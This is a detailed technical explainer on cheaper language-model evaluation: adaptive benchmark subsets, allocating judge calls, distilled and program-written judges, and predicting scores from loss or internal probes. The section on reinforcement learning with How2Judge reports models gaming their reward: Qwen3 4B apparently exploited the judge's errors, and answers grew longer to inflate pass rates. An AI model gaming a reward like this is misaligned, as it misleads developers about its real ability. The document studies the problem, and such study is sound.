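An older way to vary the effort is Flash-HELM, which Perlitz and colleagues designed in 2023 for the HELM benchmark. They reasoned that a model's exact rank matters near the top of a ranking and hardly at all near the bottom. Flash-HELM first tests a new model on 20 examples from each of HELM's 16 core scenarios and estimates its rank, with a margin of error. If even the best rank within that margin is too low to justify a more precise test, it stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with 50 examples per scenario, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them.

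Suppose a model ranks 30th after the first round, give or take six places. It can't plausibly be in the top 19, so the procedure reports its approximate rank and stops after 320 of about 65,000 examples, a 200-fold reduction. A model that might be the best is still tested on the full benchmark. On seven models that were not used to design the procedure, the ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, and the reduction was often 100-fold or more.

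A developer choosing among checkpoints could drop the weak ones in the same way. This would save less late in training, when many checkpoints score about the same and most would have to go through to the longer rounds.

Perlitz and colleagues also found that HELM's rankings changed considerably with a different selection of datasets but very little with fewer examples from each, so dropping whole datasets is the riskier way to save money. HELM ran each example with three different prompts. For the same number of calls, using more examples, with prompts assigned at random, gave a more reliable score.

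### Repeated calls to the same judge

A language-model judge can give the same answer a different score each time. Developers who want a stable score average several calls, usually the same number for every answer. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) instead allocates calls in proportion to the variance of each answer's scores, so an answer with four times the variance of another should get four times as many calls.

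The variances are unknown at the start, so the algorithm first judges every answer equally often to estimate them. Each further call goes to the answer whose average score has the largest squared standard error, which is the estimated variance divided by the number of calls that answer has had. The algorithm uses a deliberately high estimate of each variance so that an answer whose first few scores happened to agree isn't given too few calls.

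Saha and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Two small judge models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated 1,000 answers 30 times each on four qualities, such as helpfulness. Each simulated call drew one of the 30 stored ratings at random. The largest error on any answer was 16% to 36% lower than with equal allocation after 50,000 calls, and 4% to 29% lower after 100,000.

The paper claims that the method needs about half as many calls to reach the same error, but its results support this in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. The method also used 20,164 calls, about 20 per answer, before it could start reallocating. It depends on a setting that the researchers tuned on the same experiments, and with a badly chosen value, its advantage over equal allocation had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

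The objective matters more than any of this. Minimising the largest error makes sense when each answer's score will be used by itself, for instance to decide which answers go into a training set. A developer comparing checkpoints wants the average over all examples. If the true scores of different answers have variance *v*, the judge's repeated scores for one answer have variance *w*, and each of *n* answers gets *r* calls, the variance of the average is

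(*v* + *w*/*r*)/*n*.

For a fixed number of judge calls, *n* × *r*, this is smallest at *r* = 1, so judging a new answer is better than judging an old one again.

That changes when generating an answer costs much more than judging it. If generating an answer costs *g* and one judge call costs *j*, the best number of calls per answer is √((*w*/*v*) × (*g*/*j*)), or one if the result is below one. If *w* is a quarter of *v*, one call is best at the how-to project's invented prices. With the same ratio, about seven calls are best for an agent attempt that costs $1.84 and a judge call that costs one cent.

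### Agents, stronger models and rare failures

Agent benchmarks leave much less to cut because they have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, and with one attempt at each, the standard error at a 50% pass rate is already about 5 percentage points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, roughly a two- to threefold reduction. One of the agent benchmarks, SciCode, had only four tasks in that pass-rate range, too few to use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks, compared with 100 to 200 times for benchmarks of fixed questions.

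The reduced sets preserved rankings better than scores. When the researcher tested agents built on a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) that was missing from the earlier data, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but predictions of the full scores became much less accurate. A developer could use a reduced set to choose between two agents, but not to report how often either one succeeds.

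Subsets chosen using old models also become less reliable for newer ones. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no earlier model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so these ratings don't show which items are harder for a stronger model. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones, and recommended updating the items regularly. When they tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code or biology, subsets based only on which models had passed which items became less accurate, while those based on item response theory were only slightly affected. This matters when training a specialist model, because its strengths may differ from those of every model used to choose the items.

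Small samples often miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain no dangerous output about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Selecting informative items can make this worse, because a task that nearly every earlier model passed does little to measure ability and is among the first removed. A new model's failure on that task could be the most important result in the benchmark.

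Sampling also misses most individual failures. If one in 1,000 of the hypothetical service's 850,000 daily how-to conversations went badly wrong, there would be 850 failures a day, and a random daily sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about one. After a week, the operator would have a rough estimate of the failure rate, but nearly all the bad instructions would have reached users unchecked. To stop them, the operator needs a judge that can run on every conversation.

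## How is an expensive judge replaced by a smaller one?

A judge that checks every conversation, or every answer in a reinforcement-learning run, must cost little per verdict. Developers usually build such a judge by distillation, in which a teacher judge labels many outputs and a much smaller model learns to predict those labels. They can also use an existing, cheaper model, or have a language model write ordinary programs that do the judging.

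### A cheaper model off the shelf

Switching to a cheaper existing model requires no training data, so it makes sense to try that first. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate 20 research papers, a language-model judge grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, tested several candidate judges on attempts that people had already graded. It measured them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.84 and cost about $830 per paper, while the smaller o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost $66.

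At those prices, grading all 20 papers costs $16,600 with o1 and $1,320 with o3-mini. The o1 cost exceeds the roughly $9,500 that the Hugging Face article on evaluation costs gives for a whole run, including the agent. Few developers would pay $15,000 more to raise F1 by 0.01.

The gap can be much wider on other tasks. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) tested judges on five datasets of answer pairs with recorded preferences. GPT-5 picked the preferred answer 85.7% of the time, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, about 78%, and Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model tested, 48%, which is slightly worse than chance. A developer can test a few model sizes on a couple of hundred human-graded examples to see how much accuracy the smaller ones lose on a given task. If none of the cheap models is good enough, distillation may improve one of them for that task.

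### Compact translation metrics

Translation researchers have distilled their metrics since at least 2021, when Pu and colleagues made compact versions of BLEURT. The teacher, a multilingual model with about 580 million weights, scored artificially generated translations. They trained several students on those scores, one for each group of related languages, because a small model was less accurate when it had to cover all the languages at once. This approach reached 92.6% of the teacher's performance with a third of its weights.

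The best metrics then grew far beyond that size. In *xCOMET-lite*, Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024) distilled xCOMET-XXL, which has 10.7 billion weights. xCOMET-XXL scores each translation, marks the words that contain errors, and rates the severity of each error. They estimate that scoring ten million translations with it takes about 142 hours on a good consumer graphics card. An earlier project had made COMET 80% smaller and more than twice as fast, but COMET was much smaller to begin with.

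The training set started with a sample of texts already translated between English and Russian, German or Chinese. The teacher scored these translations, and only the highest-scoring ones were kept as references. Translation systems of different sizes, designs and ages then retranslated the source texts, producing 14 million examples of varying quality. This variety matters because a student trained only on good translations can't learn to recognize bad ones. The teacher labelled the examples, and the student learned to predict both the teacher's scores and the errors it marked.

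The result, xCOMET-lite, has 278 million weights, 2.6% as many as the teacher, and keeps 92.1% of the teacher's Kendall correlation with human ratings. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the teacher's correlation were 0.40, it would agree with the raters on 70% of pairs, and the student would agree on 68%. The student also did 6.4% better than COMET-22 and BLEURT-20, which have about twice as many weights.

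When developers have the judge's weights, they can also shrink the judge. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and Larionov and colleagues used it to compress xCOMET about threefold with no loss of quality. Pruning removes whole layers. Removing up to a quarter of them made xCOMET faster with little loss of quality, but removing more seriously damaged quality. Quantisation also worked on the distilled student, but pruning did not. Developers can't use either method on a judge such as GPT-5, because OpenAI sells access to the model without releasing its weights. They can still distil it, since distillation needs only the judge's verdicts.

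### How2Judge, step by step

Chang and colleagues published How2Judge in February 2026. Judging their benchmark's 7,000 procedures once with GPT-5 cost about $15, or 0.2 cents per verdict. That is cheap for a single test, but they wanted to score dozens of checkpoints and many thousands of training answers. They also wanted results that other researchers could reproduce, which is difficult with a judge that only a company can run.

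The first step was to collect procedures from 14 models: four commercial models, a small Qwen model, and nine versions of Olmo 2, some finished and some from partway through pretraining. An unfinished model with one billion weights makes different mistakes from GPT-5, and the judge would have to recognise both kinds.

GPT-5 then labelled each procedure twice, and the researchers kept only those that got the same verdict both times. They report about 73,000 labels. The double labelling removes many of GPT-5's random errors but leaves any mistakes GPT-5 makes consistently. It probably also removes many borderline procedures, so the student trains on fewer of the hardest cases.

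The researchers next deleted any training example that overlapped with the 200 procedures set aside for the human check, because the student could otherwise have done well on that check by memorising verdicts. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, for three epochs on the remaining examples.

In the final check, How2Judge agreed with the human majority slightly less often than GPT-5 did (80.5% against 83.0%). The published percentages imply that the majority failed 98 procedures and passed 102. How2Judge accepted 20 of the failed procedures, against 16 for GPT-5, and rejected 19 of the passed ones, against 18. Most of How2Judge's extra errors were therefore false passes, which matter most in a reward or a safety check.

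With only 200 examples, the size of the loss is uncertain. Both judges evaluated the same procedures, so the formula for paired comparisons applies, and the standard error of the 2.5-point difference is 2.2 points. The true loss could be close to zero or as large as 7 points. Individual annotators agreed with the other annotators on 85% to 88% of procedures, so even a human judge would have scored well below 100%.

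The human check cost $3,600, or $18 per procedure. At that price, 73,000 human labels would have cost $1.3 million, so the training labels came from GPT-5.

### Scoring checkpoints with How2Judge

The new judge was first used to score 50 checkpoints from five Olmo training runs. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, passed 6% of the tasks early in pretraining and 31% at the end. Further training on selected data raised its pass rate to 38%, and instruction training raised it to 43%. The Olmo 2 model with one billion weights began at 0.06%, or about four tasks out of 7,000, and reached only 1.6% by the end of pretraining.

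These low scores show that the judge's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. If How2Judge passed a fifth of all bad procedures, as it did in the human check, no model could score much below 20%. It evidently misses a much smaller share of a weak model's failures than of the failures in that sample. A developer should therefore check a student judge on outputs like those it will score, and repeat the check as the model being scored improves.

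The lowest scores also call for some caution. The early sign of skill in the one-billion-weight model, about 5% of the way through pretraining, was that 39 of its procedures (0.56%) passed. A few dozen false passes would be enough to produce that result.

Chang and colleagues also used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to score the same outputs from a set of commercial models. The pass rates differed between judges, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order as How2Judge, so none moved its own company's models up the ranking.

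### Training on How2Judge's verdicts

When How2Judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the pass rates of three models rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. Part of the gain could have come from the models learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the researchers also scored the same outputs with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the pass rates before and after training, in per cent.

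| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 30.3 → 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 → 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 → 24.8 (+9.2) |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 38.5 → 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 → 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 → 28.1 (+8.0) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 → 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 → 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 → 20.3 (+6.8) |

The average gain was 11.3 points under How2Judge, 9.7 under GPT-5 and 8.0 under Gemini. GPT-5 is a weak check because How2Judge learned from its verdicts, so the two share many errors. Gemini wrote some of the procedures that How2Judge learned from, but its verdicts weren't used in the training, so its scores are the best evidence that the procedures improved. Gemini is also much stricter, so the smaller gain in points under Gemini doesn't mean that the extra gain under the other judges was false. As a share of the starting score, the gains for two of the three models were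 larger under Gemini than under either of the other judges.

Qwen3 4B shows signs of having exploited How2Judge's errors. Before training, How2Judge scored this model 3 points higher than GPT-5 did, and 7 points higher afterwards. For the other two models, the gap changed by little more than a point.

Length was a larger problem. In early tests, rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when the content stayed the same. The researchers therefore added a separate length reward, which gave full credit to answers within 20% of the reference's length and rapidly less outside that range. In preliminary runs without this reward, Qwen3 4B's answers grew to 1.34 times the reference's length and Qwen3 8B's to 1.53 times. Their pass rates rose to 54% and 67%, compared with 44% and 49% with the length reward. At 67%, Qwen3 8B would have nearly matched GPT-5, which scores 68% on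 this benchmark.

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the runs without the length reward. The cause was easy to find because length is easy to measure. If the judge had favoured a confident tone instead, the same thing could have happened without any obvious measurement to reveal the cause.

Another experiment, which gave the same further training to earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, suggests that the gains with the length reward did not come only from format. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. If the model had only been learning a layout that the judge scored highly, the early checkpoint should have gained about as much as the final one. The training also did no general harm to the three models in the table, whose average scores on 12 other benchmarks rose by 0.1 to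 1.1 points.

### Small judges inside a training loop

Distillation saves the most when the judge accounts for most of the training cost. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to check factual claims against a document. The model splits a claim into questions, answers them from the document, and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim.

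A judge with 32 billion parameters supplied much of the reward. It checked whether the document could answer each question, whether the question covered a single point, and whether the answer was faithful to the document. It also tried to reach the verdict from the answers alone, first with all of them and then with each one left out in turn, to find which were necessary. An attempt with three questions takes about 13 judge calls, so eight attempts at each of 5,464 claims over two epochs take roughly a million calls.

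To replace this judge, the researchers trained eight small classifiers, one for each kind of decision. All eight share ModernBERT-large, a text-reading model with about 400 million weights, and each adds a small set of its own weights. Each classifier learned from between 1,200 and 250,000 labels that the 32-billion-weight judge had produced during earlier training. Training all eight took 24 hours on one H100 GPU. The researchers then trained the claim checker again, changing only the judge.

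| | 32-billion-weight judge | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| Duration | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy on nine in-domain benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Roy Dipta and colleagues class the last two benchmarks as out-of-domain, meaning that neither contributed to the training data, and the loss on them averages about one point. But only CoverBench fits that description, because by their own count 1,069 of the 5,464 training claims came from LLM-AggreFact. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' own labels, so errors in the small classifiers can't inflate it. These results are therefore stronger evidence for a distilled reward than the how-to results, which depend on other judges' verdicts.

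The comparison rests on one training run with each judge. In another experiment, Roy Dipta and colleagues treat a 0.4-point change on LLM-AggreFact as noise, so the losses of 0.5 and 0.6 points may be noise too. The 1.5-point loss on CoverBench is more worrying. This benchmark uses long documents, and accuracy on it also fell furthest when the researchers removed individual parts of the reward. A developer who cares about long or unfamiliar documents should test performance on them separately.

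### When a distilled judge pays for itself

If making the small judge costs *F*, a run with the teacher costs *c*ₜ and a run with the student costs *c*ₛ, the small judge pays for itself after

*F* / (*c*ₜ − *c*ₛ)

runs. For the claim checker, this is 24 / (240 − 48), or an eighth of a run. Even the first run comes out ahead, at 72 GPU-hours including the classifiers' training, compared with 240.

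That calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce the labels, because they were left over from earlier training. A developer without such labels would have to complete one run with the large judge to collect them. Two runs would then take 240 + 24 + 48 = 312 GPU-hours instead of 480, and ten would take 696 instead of 2,400. A developer who plans only one run would save no compute.

How2Judge's main cost was the labels from its teacher, GPT-5. If GPT-5 judged 73,000 procedures twice, its 146,000 verdicts cost about $313 at the benchmark's price. The smaller judge saves $15 per evaluation, so it recovers that cost after 21 evaluations, or somewhat more once we count the GPU time to train and run it. Distillation was worthwhile for the 50 Olmo checkpoints, which would have cost $750 to judge with GPT-5. A developer with only ten checkpoints to test would have spent less by using GPT-5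 directly.

The saving in reinforcement learning was small. Each batch contained four tasks with eight answers each. If every training step used one batch, a run of 1,000 steps needed 32,000 verdicts, which would have cost about $69 from GPT-5. The human check cost $3,600, far more than the labels or any of these runs. A developer needs that check for the teacher as well, so it isn't an added cost of distillation, but it keeps the whole project expensive even when the student is cheap.

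If a large judge uses the same compute for every verdict, a smaller judge trained on *n* of its verdicts saves no compute overall until it has replaced at least *n* more. The translation metric xCOMET-lite was trained on 14 million verdicts, which would take its larger teacher about 200 hours to produce on a consumer graphics card. Few translation teams score that many outputs, but Larionov and colleagues published the trained metric, so other teams can use it without generating the labels themselves. They only have to check that it works on their own languages and texts.

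### Judges written as programs

Even a small neural judge requires running a model on every answer. Huang and colleagues instead had a language model write judging programs once, then ran those programs on an ordinary processor. For each dataset, their system, PAJAMA, prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for 80 Python functions based on ten sets of criteria, such as logical coherence. Each function takes a question and one answer and returns a score. The paper's example function for coherence measures how much the vocabulary changes between parts of the answer and subtracts points for contradictions and text that breaks off.

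A single program of this kind is unreliable, so PAJAMA combines several. It rescales their scores, and each program votes for the higher-scoring answer in a pair or abstains if the scores are too close. PAJAMA tests the programs on 500 examples with known preferences, drops those that are right less than half the time, and keeps the best of the rest, fewer than 20 in all. A statistical model then estimates each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.

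The committee picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, which is about the same as Olmo 2 13B and 7.6 percentage points below GPT-5. It judged 47 times as many pairs per second as Olmo 2 13B. In at least two of the five datasets, the recorded preferences came from GPT-4, so part of this accuracy is agreement with GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues also used the programs to relabel 20,000 answer pairs from one dataset, then trained a reward model on the result. The programs cost $7.21 to write, while GPT-4's labels would have cost $363.97, or 1.8 cents each. At that price, the programs pay for themselves after about 400 pairs, or about 900 if the 500 examples also need GPT-4 labels. At GPT-5's price of 0.2 cents per how-to verdict, $7.21 would buy about 3,400 labels, so the programs' advantage shrinks as models get cheaper.

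The paper emphasises that reward models trained on the programs' labels beat those trained on GPT-4's labels on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, averaging 55.8% against 52.2% for one dataset and 61.6% against 57.5% for the other. Random guessing scores 50% on this test, so none of these reward models was good. On new pairs from the original datasets, the reward models trained on the programs' labels did worse than those trained on GPT-4's, by 5 and 7 points.

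The results of the bias tests are also mixed. The programs score each answer separately, so swapping the order of two answers never changed their verdict, while it changed between 40% and 94% of verdicts for nine language-model judges, depending on the judge. But adding decorative formatting to one answer changed 23% of the programs' verdicts, a larger share than for any of the nine judges. Averaged over the four biases that don't involve order, the programs were less stable than six of the nine judges.

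Developers can at least see the cause of such a bias in the code and edit it. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings and made other changes, formatting changed 14% of the verdicts, down from 23%, but the answer with more formatting won slightly more often than before.

Programs work best for properties that code can count, such as length, repetition or missing sections. A general program for judging coherence would not include the fact that an apartment sale requires a 30-day wait. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that sends uncertain pairs to a language model.

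### Errors that a student can't fix

How2Judge inherited 27 of its 39 disagreements with the human majority from GPT-5. A larger student or more labels from GPT-5 could remove at most the other 12.

Developers need information from outside the teacher to reduce the errors it shares with the student. They can rewrite the criteria in the teacher's prompt, correct faulty references, or add human labels for the kinds of cases where people and the teacher tend to disagree. They can use the 200 human verdicts to decide where to start, but there are too few to train on, and they stop being a useful test if the student learns from them.

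The teacher can also influence which examples the student trains on. xCOMET-XXL was used both to choose the reference translations in xCOMET-lite's training set and to label the examples. If xCOMET-XXL overrates a certain kind of bad translation, such translations may end up as references, and the student may then learn to score other translations against them.

Errors can pass through more models when the student supplies a reward. The claim checker learned from small classifiers, which had learned from a larger judge. Roy Dipta and colleagues warn that a model under sustained training can inherit its judge's blind spots. In their case, benchmark labels provided a check on the final model. Without such labels, as with how-to procedures, people have to grade some of the trained model's outputs, because checking the judge before training can't cover answers the model had not yet learned to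 write.

A student's standards are also fixed when it is trained. If Chang and colleagues changed their definition of a critical failure, they could edit GPT-5's prompt in minutes, but How2Judge would need new labels and another round of fine-tuning. It would also need both to benefit from a better teacher.

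## Can a checkpoint's score be predicted without generating answers?

Even the cheapest judge needs answers to score. Predicting the score without generating answers removes both *g* and *j* from the cost formula, regardless of how many answers per prompt the developer would have wanted. The only remaining cost is having the model read some text. Reading is much faster than writing because a language model can process existing text in one pass through its network but needs a separate pass for every token it writes.

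Some methods predict a checkpoint's score from the probability the model gives to a known good answer. Others use a probe, which predicts the score from the model's internal activations after it has processed the question.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

If a model gives probability *p* to the next token of an existing text, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the loss on the text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of picking each token from seven equally likely ones.

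Neither number is comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, and each one is harder. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer) / (number of bytes in the answer).

P(answer) is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/16. That is 4 bits spread over 8 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the figure falls to 0.25, so lower is better.

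The choice of text matters more than the choice of unit. Validation loss usually measures how well the model predicts general text such as web pages, while bits per byte on a reference answer measures how well the model predicts a solution to the task.

### When a lower loss means more correct answers

Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. The model solves 1% of such problems if that chance is 80%, 12% if it is 90%, 36% if it is 95%, and 82% if it is 99%. As the chance rises from 80% to 90%, the loss per step halves, from 0.22 to 0.11, while the success rate remains low. The loss on a reference solution can therefore show progress in a small model or an early checkpoint that still fails almost every problem.

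*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of a model with one billion weights on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was noisy and even drifted downwards during training, although larger models trained on the same data steadily improved. The small model's loss on the reference solutions, however, fell smoothly.

The loss can also improve without the answers getting better. It is an average over all the tokens, and only a few tokens in the apartment procedure state the 30-day wait, so a model that couldn't predict the wait would have only a slightly higher loss. The loss is also computed with the reference solution's correct earlier steps in the context, but a model generating its own solution has to continue from its own mistakes. And the loss may be higher because the model assigns more probability to a different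 wording that is just as correct.

To reduce the problem with wording, Koh and colleagues replaced the benchmarks' own answers with reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions from a leading model. The small model predicted these much better, with a loss 75% lower on average across five benchmarks. The researchers then tested how well different measures of the small model predicted the accuracy of a 13-billion-weight model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that each measure explains.

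| Benchmark | Small model's accuracy | Loss on the benchmark's answer | Loss on a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ARC-C (science) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The benchmarks' own answers worked well for mathematics and fairly well for code, where they are full solutions, but badly for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where they are short. The full method, rBridge, also gives more weight to tokens that the leading model was confident about, to reduce the influence of formatting. This weighting raised the average R² only from 0.867 to 0.874, so nearly all the benefit came from the traces, which cost less than $10 per benchmark.

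Each of these fits compares the two models at 15 points in the same kind of training run. Both models improve as they see more data, so any measure that moves steadily during training would fit fairly well. It is harder to predict which of two different training sets will produce the better model.

### Olmo 3's two test suites

The developers of Olmo 3 faced that harder problem when they chose its training data. They wanted to use small models to compare many possible mixtures, but small models score no better than chance on many benchmarks. They divided their evaluation into two suites (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

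*Base Main* measures what the model can do by running its generated code, checking its final answers to mathematics problems and scoring multiple-choice questions. The developers used it for decisions about the final pretraining run and midtraining, a later stage on selected data. *Base Easy* is for models with up to about one billion weights and measures bits per byte on reference answers, mostly for the same tasks. The reference is the correct option for multiple-choice questions and a human-written solution for mathematics and Python. Human-written solutions were not available for other programming languages, so OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the references.

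The developers first checked which measures gave a useful signal at each model size, using 25 small models from the Olmo 2 project and 70 open models from other developers. Their largest experiments with training data used a one-billion-weight model and 100 billion tokens. Base Main was too hard to show improvement at that scale, but Base Easy showed improvement in models as small as 190 million weights. Much larger models still had room to improve on Base Main.

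Ettinger and colleagues also checked whether models that did better on Base Easy did better on Base Main. They report that the rankings agree and plot the relationship, but they don't state a correlation in the text, so it's hard to judge how often a small difference in bits per byte would predict the wrong ranking.

In a third check, for noise, the developers compared how much each benchmark's score fluctuated over the last 50 checkpoints of an Olmo 2 model with how much it differed between models trained with similar amounts of compute. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between giving the more common answer and the less common one. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could.

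General chat had no reference answers of this kind, so the developers used a *masked perplexity*. They trained a small model briefly on a few per cent of a set of chats and noted which tokens became much easier to predict. Those tokens probably reflect the chats' style more than their content, so the developers excluded them and calculated perplexity on the assistant's remaining tokens.

To choose the data mixture, they trained many models with 30 million weights, each on three billion tokens mixed in different proportions. They used about five models for every category of data, so 24 web topics would need about 120. A regression predicted bits per byte on each task for any other mixture, and a search found the mixture with the lowest predicted average. Such a search can find a mixture that improves scores on the test suite without making the model better in general.

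For this reason the developers held out four benchmarks: MMLU Pro for knowledge, LBPP for code, DeepMind Math for mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard for a broad range of other tasks. They did not run Olmo 3 on them before its release. The results are reassuring, because scores in mathematics and code rose on the held-out benchmarks as well as the development ones. From the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 to the Olmo 3 model of the same size, the mathematics score rose by 8.0 points on the development benchmarks and 7.6 on the held-out one, and the code score rose by 19.2 and 13.6 points. But many things changed between the two models, so these results test the whole development process and not Base Easy alone.

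### Small models that predict large ones

DataDecide is a collection of models that other researchers trained to study such choices. For each of 25 sets of pretraining text, it includes a model of about one billion weights and many smaller ones. The test is whether the small models can be used to predict which of two sets produces the better large model, where random guessing would be right half the time.

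rBridge ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly using models of 4 million to 98 million weights. The best of five older measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Koh and colleagues also fitted a curve that predicts a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy from a one-billion-weight model's loss, then applied it to a new training set. The curve ranked the old and new sets correctly on all five benchmarks. Its predictions for the new set were within 1.5 points on four of them, but on CommonsenseQA it predicted 54.3% and the true score was 44.6%.

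*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) takes more information from the same kind of reading. The model reads an expert's solution, and at each token a program records ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five choices, where it ranked, and how uncertain the model was. The program then averages each statistic in eight ways, some of which emphasise rare tokens or points where the model was unsure, to produce 80 measures from a single pass.

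On DataDecide, the best of these measures ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the large model. Matching that accuracy by testing the small models on benchmarks would take more than a tenth of the large model's training compute. But Patel and colleagues chose the best measure from 80 after seeing how all 80 performed on the same 25 training sets, so the 85% is probably somewhat too high.

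They also ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The older measures did badly, with a rank correlation with accuracy of only 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. A measure that tracks one training run well can therefore be poor at comparing models from different developers. Differences in writing style are a likely reason, because further training can change which wording a model tends to produce without changing which problems it can solve.

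The researchers fitted a combination of the 80 measures to models' scores on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, and it reached 0.81. A developer with four sets of scores could instead rank the models by their average, but the main comparison doesn't include that simpler method. It could be hard to beat, since a model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks will often do well on a fifth.

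Patel and colleagues also used checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 up to step 80,000 to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Their method missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for a curve based only on the amount of training. It was the best method on only five of the ten benchmarks, and their results don't support their claim that it was comparable to the other methods on the rest. On OpenBookQA, it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on training was almost exact.

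None of these experiments covers open-ended writing, translation or agents, where evaluation is often most expensive. On the how-to benchmark, the rank correlation between scores and perplexity ranged from 0.233 to 0.967 across five training runs, which is a reason for caution in those areas.

In robotics, predicting a score without generating answers means predicting it without having the robot attempt the task. In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which validation loss predicted robots' success rates poorly. They use a related measure to estimate instead how much extra training a robot model needs for a new task. They give the model a few successful demonstrations and measure how far its predicted movements depart from them. Across 17 tasks, this difference was related to how much the success rate rose as they trained the model on 50, 150 and then 500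 demonstrations. For one model, they left out the 29% of runs that collapsed with 500 demonstrations, so the result applies only to training that goes well.

### Predicting success from hidden states

A reference answer isn't necessary if the model's activations show whether it is likely to succeed. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) built a probe that predicts the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. The probe reads the model's hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer of the network to the next, while the model processes the question.

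The probe's training data came from one checkpoint, which answered about 30,000 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, eight times each. Each question's label was the share of its answers that were correct. The probe is a small language-model network. Each of its layers combines the output of the probe's previous layer with the main model's hidden states at the matching depth, and the last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the label. The developer can then give new questions to later checkpoints and average the probe's predictions to estimate the benchmark score.

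Liu and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They count a question as solved if the model answers it correctly in at least half of its attempts. AUROC is the probability that the probe predicts a higher value for a randomly chosen solved question than for a randomly chosen unsolved one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

On Olmo 3 7B at step 800,000, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.789 across six benchmarks, compared with 0.580 for a prediction based on loss. Its AUROC ranged from 0.674 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 0.916 on HumanEval, which had only 64 test questions. A simpler linear probe fitted to each layer averaged 0.581, about the same as the loss-based prediction.

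This comparison uses the model's loss on the question. A low loss means the model could easily predict the question's wording, which has little to do with whether it can answer the question. Base Easy and rBridge use loss on a reference answer. The comparison doesn't test that measure, so it can't show that a probe is better than either method.

### How much time the probe saves

For the base model, which has had no instruction training, generating and evaluating answers took 0.78 hours per checkpoint, while the probe took 0.05 hours (three minutes), making it 15.6 times faster. The probe was 61.4 times faster for the instruction-trained model and 231.8 times faster for the reasoning model, because these models generate longer answers and the probe uses only the question.

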